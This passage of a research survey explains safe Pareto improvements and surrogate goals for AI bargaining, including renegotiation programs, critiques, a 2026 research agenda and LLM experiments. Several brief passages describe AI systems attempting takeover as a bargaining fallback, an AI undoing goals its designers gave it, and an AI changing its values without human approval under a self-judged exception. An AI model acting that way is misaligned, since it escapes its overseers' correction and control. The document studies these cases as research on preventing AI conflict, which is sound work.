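Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a principal can gain without solving the selection problem by giving a "dove-ish" instruction to accept whatever SPI the other side demands, as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. In a game like this one, every such SPI removes the war. Suppose that each commission demands with probability 1/6, so that war has probability 1/36. Bobbesia's expected payoff is 30/36 by default, 35/36 if it accepts Aliceland's favourite SPI, and 36/36 if it gets its own. If the default is played when both sides hold out, Bobbesia should insist on its own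 SPI only if it thinks Aliceland will give in with probability above 5/6.

With these numbers, complying is the better choice because the two SPIs differ by much less than either differs from war. In the token games that Sauerberg and Oesterheld sampled, by contrast, a player left with the other's favourite SPI lost most of her possible gain on average. A principal known to accept anything also gives the others no reason to offer more.

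### The justification gap

Oesterheld later raised a more basic difficulty in a post titled *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. An SPI is better than the default instructions, but a principal can choose among many instructions besides those two. Aliceland could publish an order for Alice to invade whatever happens. If Bob then yields, Aliceland gets 2, compared with an average of 1 under the SPI if the commissions play symmetrically. The same difficulty arose with the plain commitment in the Complicated Temptation Game.

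DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* explains the gap using the definition, which requires only that Π(G′) be at least as good as Π(G) for every way Π that the representatives might play. Π(G′) may still be worse than Π(G*) for some other game G* that the principals could have told them to play. The only reason to treat G as the right comparison is that it is the game the principals would have them play if they gave the matter no thought.

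One solution Oesterheld considers, "decision factorization", splits the choice of instructions into parts. With surrogate goals, he writes, a principal must adopt the goal before deciding about other commitments. In the Demand Game, Aliceland would first agree to settle any clash without armies and then decide how stubbornly Alice should press her claim. However stubborn she is, a clash does less harm than it would have without the agreement. The sequence matters because an unconditional order to invade, once in force, rules out an instruction to stay unarmed.

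DiGiovanni suggests closing the gap by looking for a change that improves on any instructions the principals might have chosen, so that no default has a special status. Even then, a principal may not want to agree to a change that would leave everyone better off once all had adopted it, if being willing to agree leads the others to bargain harder.

### A program that tries again

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, by Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé of the Center on Long-Term Risk, addresses both questions. It drops the assumption that principals have no probabilities. Each principal has beliefs, which may be wrong, about which program the other will submit, and chooses the program with the highest expected payoff given those beliefs. The paper calls a set of programs and beliefs that meets this condition a subjective equilibrium.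 Principals in a subjective equilibrium can easily fail to coordinate.

In its Scheduling Game, two principals have AI assistants arrange a meeting. They meet only if the assistants pick the same slot. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. Suppose the first principal expects the second to use one of two programs. One always picks slot 2. The other yields, picking slot 1 if it faces a program that always picks slot 1, and slot 2 otherwise. If she thinks the yielding program has probability q, always picking slot 1 earns her 3q on average, while always picking slot 2 earns her 1. She should therefore insist on slot 1 if q is above 1/3. If the second principal reasons the same way about her, both insist on their own slots and they never meet.

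A renegotiation program adds a second attempt. It contains a default program, which is whatever the principal would have submitted anyway, and a renegotiation function, which assigns to each outcome a replacement at least as good for everyone, and for some outcomes better. The program runs as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its default program against the other program and stops there.
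2. If so, it computes the default outcome, which is what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. It applies both renegotiation functions to that outcome and compares the results.
4. If the results are the same, it plays its part in the replacement outcome.
5. If they differ, it plays its part in the default outcome.

In the Scheduling Game, both functions could replace any mismatch with slot 3, which gives each principal 1 instead of 0. The replacement outcome can still be bad. In DiGiovanni's example, two AI systems bargain over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and backs this with a doomsday device. Their renegotiation programs keep these demands, but if bargaining fails, both propose that each side attempt a takeover without using one.

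Adding the same renegotiation function to both programs is an SPI whatever the default programs are, since the outcome either stays the same or improves. Closing the justification gap requires this kind of change. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé then show that neither principal has a reason to refuse it. If the other principal's program doesn't renegotiate, or proposes a different replacement, the default programs determine the outcome, as before. If the proposals match, the principal does at least as well as before.

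The argument assumes that nobody punishes renegotiation, meaning that a program that does not end up renegotiating must respond to a renegotiation program just as it would to that program's default. The paper's justification is that the renegotiation program and its default behave identically towards such a program. The argument also assumes that an indifferent principal chooses to renegotiate.

### Accepting a set of outcomes

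So far the programs must propose exactly the same replacement, which brings back the selection problem. If one principal's function replaces a mismatch with slot 1 and the other's replaces it with slot 2, they still don't meet. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé therefore let each program name a set of acceptable replacements. Like the first algorithm, their Algorithm 2 starts by checking the other program and computing the default outcome. It then finds the outcomes that both sets contain. If there are any, a rule fixed in advance picks one that no other shared outcome improves on for everyone. Otherwise, the default outcome stands.

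The principals have to use the same rule, but they have no reason to prefer different ones. Any result available under one rule is available under another, because a principal who dislikes a rule can compensate by changing the set she offers.

Each principal must now decide how much to accept. The paper's answer uses the Pareto meet minimum, a term from Matthew Rabin's work on communication before a game. An outcome is efficient if no party can do better without another doing worse. The Pareto meet minimum gives each party its lowest payoff across all efficient outcomes. In a bargain over a divisible prize, this is what a party would get by conceding everything.

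Macé and colleagues illustrate it with the Costly War game. Aliceland and Bobbesia can divide a territory worth 100 in any way, but if their demands are incompatible, they fight and each loses 50. The efficient outcomes are the divisions of the 100, and each country's worst division gives it 0. The Pareto meet minimum is therefore (0, 0), compared with (−50, −50) for war. A lottery with equal chances of war and an even split would also give each country an expected payoff of 0, so the guarantee applies to payoffs and does not by itself ensure peace.

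Suppose Aliceland thinks Bobbesia will concede to a demand for 70 with probability 0.8, and will otherwise insist on 60 for itself. If Aliceland demands only 40, it gets 40 for certain. If it demands 70, it expects 0.8 × 70 − 0.2 × 50 = 46, so it demands 70. The table shows what Aliceland demands when the countries agree on different fallbacks in case bargaining fails.

| If bargaining fails | What a conceding Bobbesia does | Aliceland's expected payoff |
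|---|---|---|
| War, (−50, −50) | Concedes and gets 30 | 46 |
| Pareto meet minimum, (0, 0) | Concedes and gets 30 | 56 |
| Even split, (50, 50) | Refuses and gets 50 | 50 |

The fallback of (0, 0) saves Aliceland 50 whenever bargaining fails, and it doesn't reward Bobbesia for refusing, since Bobbesia would get no more than by conceding everything. Aliceland would also prefer an even split to war, but it prefers the (0, 0) fallback to both because an even split would reward refusal and so weaken Aliceland's threat to hold out. This comparison holds the demand fixed, although making failure less harmful can encourage higher demands. If the probability of concession were 0.7, for example, Aliceland would demand 70 with the fallback and 40 without it.

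In the formal version, each country adds slightly more than the point (0, 0) to its set. After a war, Aliceland adds every outcome that gives Bobbesia exactly 0 and itself anything from 0 to 100. Bobbesia does the same with the roles reversed. The additions overlap only at (0, 0), so the countries can always agree on that point, while each leaves room for an outcome it would like better. In general, a principal adds the outcomes that give the other principal exactly the larger of his current payoff and his Pareto meet minimum, and give her at least the larger of her own current payoff and minimum. The paper calls these outcomes her Pareto meet projection.

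The outcomes a principal adds have to depend on the other principal's program. Suppose renegotiation against one version of Bobbesia's program would have ended at (40, −5). If Aliceland accepted (0, 0) against every program, the rule might pick (0, 0) instead, and Aliceland would lose 40. With a conditional set, Aliceland adds only outcomes against this program that give it at least 40 and raise Bobbesia's payoff to 0.

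Theorem 3 of the paper applies to any subjective equilibrium in which someone gets less than the Pareto meet minimum. If every principal extends her program in this way, the result is another subjective equilibrium with the same beliefs, in which everyone gets at least the minimum. The principals need not predict each other correctly, whereas Rabin had guaranteed the same minimum only for players who know each other's strategies. Eliezer Yudkowsky had described a joint procedure that achieves it, but had not shown that each player would choose to take part.

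The guarantee covers only this minimum. If renegotiation ends at (30, 20) in the Costly War game, half the territory's value is lost, but both countries are above their minimum. Aliceland adds only outcomes that leave Bobbesia at 20, and Bobbesia adds only outcomes that leave Aliceland at 30. The only outcome they both add is (30, 20), so the result stays the same. The paper proves that in games where the parties' interests partly conflict, there are always beliefs under which they get no more than the minimum, even if they can renegotiate repeatedly. Each party may refuse everything except her own favourite outcome because she is so confident that the other will eventually accept it.

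### The assumptions and a flaw

Theorem 3 assumes that the principals commit simultaneously. If one could publish her program first, she might use it to influence the other's choice. Macé and colleagues add that a principal must either regard her own choice as negligible evidence about the other's or ignore such evidence. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work in which the core of the argument seems to hold without simultaneous commitment, but says this needs a more careful check.

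The theorem also requires each principal to be certain that extending her set won't lead the other program to withdraw outcomes it would otherwise have accepted, and that programs which opt out of renegotiation won't treat her worse for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni notes an objection from James Faville and Lukas Finnveden that a principal who fears exploitation may avoid using detailed information about the other program and look only at something crude, such as whether it uses SPIs at all. She might then bargain harder against every program that does.

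Finnveden also found a flaw, which DiGiovanni has acknowledged, in the extended version of Algorithm 2. The program offers its fallback to any program that uses the same kind of renegotiation, however aggressively that program renegotiates. Suppose Bobbesia would have accepted 40 in renegotiation because the alternative was war, worth −50 to it. Holding out for 70 would have put 90 at risk. With a fallback of 0 assured, holding out risks only 40. Aliceland's offer can therefore make Bobbesia less willing to settle, which the theorem assumes will not happen. The proof still holds under that assumption, but it is much less plausible for this algorithm.

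DiGiovanni proposes to fix this by making the offer conditional. Aliceland would offer the fallback only if Bobbesia's program did not bargain harder because of the offer. Bobbesia would then have no reason to bargain harder, since doing so would forfeit the fallback that made hard bargaining less risky. The change looks straightforward to him, but he has not yet confirmed that it works formally.

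The repair relies more heavily on another of the paper's requirements, that each side can verify how the other's program would have responded to a different program. To apply the condition, Aliceland has to know what Bobbesia would have accepted had there been no fallback. In a program game, where each side sees the other's program exactly and every program is certain to finish running, Aliceland could learn this by reading the code. A parliament that instructs a human commission has no code to show. For AI systems, DiGiovanni asks whether a surrogate goal could make the check unnecessary, since the other side might then need to verify only that the system's goal had changed.

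## Surrogate goals for AI systems: the proposal, its critics and the research agendas

Surrogate goals are several years older than the formal theory of SPIs. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016 while at the Center, which then had a different name. The Center studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems. Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) was the first published account and introduced the term.

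In Baumann's example, an extortionist can get money from a woman by threatening to kill her. She therefore makes herself care as much about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across as she does about staying alive. He can now threaten to make the sphere instead. She may still pay, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive. People can hardly rewrite their own goals like this, but a developer could give an AI system such a goal from the start.

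Eliezer Yudkowsky independently arrived at a similar idea. He worried that AI systems might end up maximising whatever their designers most want to avoid, and considered giving such a system something harmless to regard as the worst outcome. Baumann reports that Yudkowsky rejected the idea because the system would have reason to undo the change. An AI whose surrogate goal concerns platinum spheres could protect that goal with a second surrogate, or delete it so that nobody can threaten it. Baumann replies that the system could also care about keeping its new goals, though he isn't sure this is satisfactory. A commenter on his post suggested choosing an event that sometimes happens naturally, which would give the system a lasting reason to keep the goal. However, the system would then spend resources preventing the event even when nobody was making threats.

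### One threat with two possible targets

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a business owner who leaves some decisions to an AI agent. A rival threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. To prepare for such threats, the owner had already told his agent to care as much about the rival burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on hostile adverts.

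Suppose leaving the market would cost the owner $300 and gain the rival $200, the adverts would cost the owner $500, and the owner's agent gives in with probability 0.7. If the rival can make the same demand by threatening to burn $99, the two threats compare as follows.

| Threat | Rival's cost if she carries it out | Owner's loss if she carries it out | Rival's expected gain | Owner's expected loss |
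|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile adverts | $100 | $500 | $110 | $360 |
| Burning money | $99 | $0 | $110.30 | $210 |

The owner still loses $300 whenever his agent gives in, but he no longer loses $500 when it refuses. The rival is willing to switch because her chance of getting her way is the same and a failed threat costs her a dollar less. If both threats cost her $100, she would be indifferent and might stay with the adverts.

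DiGiovanni states the condition more generally. A target's policy is α-concession-equivalent if it makes the target as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goal that would be α times as bad for the threatener to carry out. Here α is 100/99. An α just above 1 is enough if the threatener fully trusts the policy, and a larger α can compensate her for the risk that the target will ignore the surrogate threat. DiGiovanni calls the result an approximate SPI because the discount may lead the threatener to demand very slightly more.

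The owner could instead keep the costs equal and have his agent give in less often to threats against his business. But Oesterheld and colleagues point out that if a rival overlooks the surrogate goal, the agent's response to ordinary threats will have changed, perhaps for the worse.

### Leaving the threatener no better or worse off

Baumann wants a surrogate goal to be "threatener-neutral", meaning that it makes threats neither more nor less attractive. A goal that makes threats more attractive invites extortion. Threateners have reason to punish anyone who adopts a goal that makes threats less attractive, and they would direct the punishment at the original goal, because the target cares only about that goal when deciding whether to adopt another. Committing never to give in risks the same punishment. Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal before trying such tactics, so that any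 punishment for them falls on the surrogate.

Neutrality is hard to maintain because costs change. Better mining could make a platinum sphere cheap, while industrial demand could make it unaffordable. Baumann would therefore tie the surrogate to the original goal, so that threats against both become easier or harder together. The two must still be separate enough that one act cannot harm both. "Preventing murder" would be a useless surrogate for someone who fears death, since a single death threat would target both goals. He also prefers a surrogate that comes in degrees, so that a threatener who wants to raise the stakes can threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

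Even a well-chosen goal can fail if the two sides know different things, as Baumann explains in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. Suppose the rival part-owns the local newspaper and pays only $80 for adverts that the owner believes cost $100. Burning $99 would then cost the rival more than the adverts, so she would go back to threatening the adverts. To prevent this, the owner's agent would have to take the burning of perhaps $75 as seriously as the adverts. That would improve the chance of deflecting threats but weaken the owner's bargaining position, because threats would become cheaper for every rival who pays full price.

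Credibility conflicts with another of Baumann's requirements, that the surrogate goal shouldn't interfere with ordinary behaviour. Observers infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. They can see that an agent values survival if it avoids danger every day, but they have no sign that it minds platinum spheres if it never does anything about them. The agent could provide that sign by spending resources on preventing spheres, but this would leave fewer for its real goals. Baumann hopes that developers can avoid this problem by building AI systems whose goals others can inspect directly.

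### Bargaining harder because conflict is cheap

The theory of SPIs compares how the same representatives would play two games. Vojtěch Kovařík, whose critique the Center funded, objected that this framing is unrealistic because principals who expect an SPI may choose different representatives or instruct them differently. He compared the theory's assumption to a scenario in which a fairy, whose existence nobody had suspected, offers the principals a contract after their representatives have left.

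His example is a merchant's caravan that passes through a forest where bandits live. By default, the bandits demand goods at gunpoint and the caravan gives in. Under the safe Pareto improvement (SPI), the bandits come unarmed and the caravan responds as it would to armed bandits. The merchant's payoff is listed first.

| | Bandits armed, no SPI | Bandits unarmed, SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Caravan gives in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
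| Caravan resists | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

Whatever the caravan does, both sides are better off under the SPI. But a merchant who expects unarmed bandits will order the caravan to resist, which earns 9 instead of 4. The bandits still prefer to come unarmed against a caravan that resists, since they lose 1 instead of 2. The bottom right cell is therefore the table's only equilibrium, and the bandits' payoff falls from 3 to −1.

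This can happen without the merchant intending it. If merchants and bandits meet at random, resisting has the higher average payoff once more than half of the bandits use the SPI, so merchants whose caravans resist will prosper. The bandits may eventually take up farming, which gives them a payoff of 1. That would harm no one else, but Kovařík notes that the same payoffs could describe rangers who protect the road and whose departure would also hurt the merchant. If the bandits could commit first, and the merchant could see or predict their choice, they would refuse the SPI and keep their guns, because the merchant would then order the caravan to give in.

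Oesterheld replied that he and Conitzer already knew that principals must make their other decisions as they would have without the SPI, and that this is often achievable. For example, an agent that changes its own goals at once will make all its later decisions with the new goals. In an isolated dispute, two parties could send lawyers and agree by contract to pay them only according to the payoffs of the replacement game. A client could beg her lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer would lose money by obeying. Oesterheld conceded that she might hire a more aggressive lawyer to begin with, and Kovařík suspected that people are better at this than they realise. Oesterheld also accepted that it would be a problem if someone planning to use surrogate goals in 20 years made many decisions differently in the meantime because of that plan.

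The lawyers' contract works because it leaves the client little to decide after the SPI is in place. An AI developer makes many decisions over several years about how stubborn a system will be, so Kovařík's objection is stronger in that case. He guessed, with about 75% confidence, that SPIs will turn out to restate methods people already use informally, such as keeping a quarrel to shouting or stopping a fistfight short of murder.

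### Two conditions on demands

DiGiovanni has since proposed two conditions that a party might want to check before joining an SPI. Both concern how much the other side demands.

- *Participation independence*: the agent makes the same demands as it would have made if its counterpart had not taken part in the SPI.
- *Foreknowledge independence*: the agent makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known beforehand that its counterpart would not take part.

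An agent can meet the first condition and fail the second. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands 60% of the disputed resource whether or not its counterpart takes part in the SPI. It would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the counterpart would stay out. If the counterpart does stay out and insists on half, the demand for 60% leads to a conflict that no SPI makes milder, even though the two sides could have settled at 50%.

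The argument for participation independence is that a party joining an SPI with an agent that has this property is in no worse a bargaining position than if it had refused. DiGiovanni finds the case for foreknowledge independence less clear, though some researchers think it important. Its advantage is that giving an AI system an SPI would not raise the system's demands against others who don't use one.

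The choice between participation independence and foreknowledge independence matters in Kovařík's caravan example. If the merchant fixes the order to resist without seeing what the bandits do, the order satisfies participation independence because it would have been the same had they come armed. It violates foreknowledge independence because he would have ordered the caravan to give in if he had known they would be armed. Participation independence protects the bandits from losing by joining once the order exists, but not from an order that the merchant gave only because he expected them to join.

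A similar distinction came up in the discussion of Kovařík's critique. One commenter wanted the caravan to commit to the policy it would have chosen if all bandits were armed, instead of merely treating armed and unarmed bandits alike. Kovařík agreed that this would meet his objection, but he couldn't see how people would make such a commitment, because a world without SPIs might have had such a different history that nobody could say what the merchant would have done in it. He thought the commitment was more realistic for very advanced AI systems.

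If foreknowledge independence is necessary, the order of decisions matters more. An AI system that adopts a surrogate goal before it sets its demands can lose from threats against that goal. If its developers set the demands first, they know that those threats will harm nothing they care about.

### The Center's 2026 agenda

DiGiovanni wrote the agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which plans to study such conditions and to keep SPIs available to future AI systems. He expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default, since everyone gains from them, but he doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely, and the conflicts SPIs could prevent might be catastrophic. He mainly fears that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, will make early commitments that rule SPIs out.

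For example, two AIs might each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. The successors would then be committed to demands that add up to 120%. Each AI could promise to back down if the demands were incompatible, but it might expect the other to exploit that promise by demanding more.

A safety rule that forbids an AI to change its values without human approval could also prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal, if a war between AIs killed everyone who could approve the change. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no human can be reached, and believes it would add little risk of the AI acquiring harmful values. A developer might be less confident, because the AI itself would have to judge whether the exception applied.

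Even a highly capable AI might still need such precautions if it followed a policy under which threatening it never benefits the threatener. The policy deters only those who know about it before they commit to a threat, and a threatener who expected a different policy may already be bound to carry out its threat.

In the first of the agenda's three workstreams, researchers will test whether current models recommend commitments that rule out SPIs, misunderstand what an SPI is, or fail to look for alternatives before an irreversible decision. They will start with chat conversations, then test negotiations between AI agents. They will also try simple remedies, such as giving a model reading material on SPIs. DiGiovanni admits that clear failures may be rare and that results from today's models may not apply well to later ones. He restricts the tests to unambiguous mistakes because wider attempts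 to change how models bargain could do harm.

The second workstream covers the theory, including the two independence conditions, and a pitch to AI companies for steps that take little effort and keep SPIs possible. The pitch would mention historical precedents, such as single combat between champions in place of a battle.

In the third, the Center will prepare to hand over research on SPIs to AI assistants. DiGiovanni reports that current models are "mostly poor" at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with plenty of context. This is an informal impression without published scores. He expects the range of tasks models can help with may grow quickly, and the Center is building a benchmark to track this, with tasks such as finding errors in theoretical claims and telling serious objections from merely plausible ones.

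### Surrogate goals in language models

In April 2026 Oesterheld and colleagues published what was, to their knowledge, the first experimental work on surrogate goals or SPIs. They count it as research in cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can cooperate with people and each other, and cite Conitzer and Oesterheld's 2023 paper on the foundations of that field. The Center on Long-Term Risk funded part of the work.

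They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. They wanted a model with the surrogate goal to give in to the threat to burn money exactly as often as the same model without that goal gave in to the threat to spread rumours. A third version contained a pointless threat, which the model should ignore.

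Some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, perhaps because people who make threats in ordinary text usually have a reason to expect them to work. The researchers therefore adjusted the instructions until the models' default responses varied and depended on the threat.

They compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained the surrogate goal. Another was fine-tuning, further training on example responses. The third method divided the task into three steps, each in a separate conversation:

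1. The model decides whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat.
2. If it does, the model rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat.
3. The model responds to the rewritten scenario without seeing the original or any mention of surrogate goals.

The separation matters because a model that can identify a threat as a surrogate may refuse more often, since refusing will not harm its user. The fourth method was the same except that the researchers fine-tuned a model for the rewriting step.

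Fine-tuning matched the target behaviour best, with the three-step method close behind and the simple prompt far worse. The researchers also tested for interference in 1,216 scenarios where money might burn without anyone making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning and more than 10 for the simple prompt when models answered without reasoning first. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall, but it worked badly with GPT-3.5, which refused so many rewriting requests that it gave usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

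The experiment tested only how the target responds to threats, not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it. Each surrogate threat also had an obvious ordinary counterpart, and the model could only give in or refuse. With more options, the matching response could be unclear. For example, if the restaurant owner could answer rumours with an advertising campaign, it would be unclear how he should respond to a threat to burn money. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, and newer ones should find it easier to detect and rewrite surrogate threats.

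### Do models play relabelled games alike?

SPIs that change a game's labels or payoffs work only if representatives play isomorphic games the same way. Recent experiments give reason to doubt that language models do this, though none of the experiments involved an SPI.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Three large open models played 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves and cooperated every time when asked for an immediate answer. When the researchers replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels but kept the payoffs the same, the models no longer cooperated every time. Reasoning also weakened cooperation, and Llama-3-70B went from always cooperating to almost always defecting when it reasoned step by step.

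Changing the scale of the payoffs can also affect how models play. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied all the penalties in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. In theory this should not affect play, but all five commercial models responded to it. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate varied between 37% and 45%, and Grok 4.20's between 27% and 91%. The largest changes came with very small payoffs. The token game for Chicken with Concede halves the differences between payoffs, so it relies on players ignoring changes of scale.

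Changing the story can have an even larger effect. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, estimated from an older study's charts that GPT-4 never cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma set in a business meeting but did so 99% of the time in one between friends. This is weaker evidence because they ran no new tests and because a story about friends may change what a player cares about. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) includes a game in which two players must choose the same option without communicating. Models did so 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and the researchers attribute the difference to focal points. A representative that uses names to coordinate may play differently when the names change.

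In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), renaming actions from A and B to Z and Y barely affected how accurately researchers could read off the models' beliefs about their opponents, but the models still favoured particular letters when choosing their actions.

Developers who want to use SPIs therefore can't assume matching play, but they may be able to build it in. In the three-step method, the model that makes the decision receives only an ordinary threat, so its sensitivity to labels does no harm as long as the earlier steps detect and rewrite the surrogate threat correctly.
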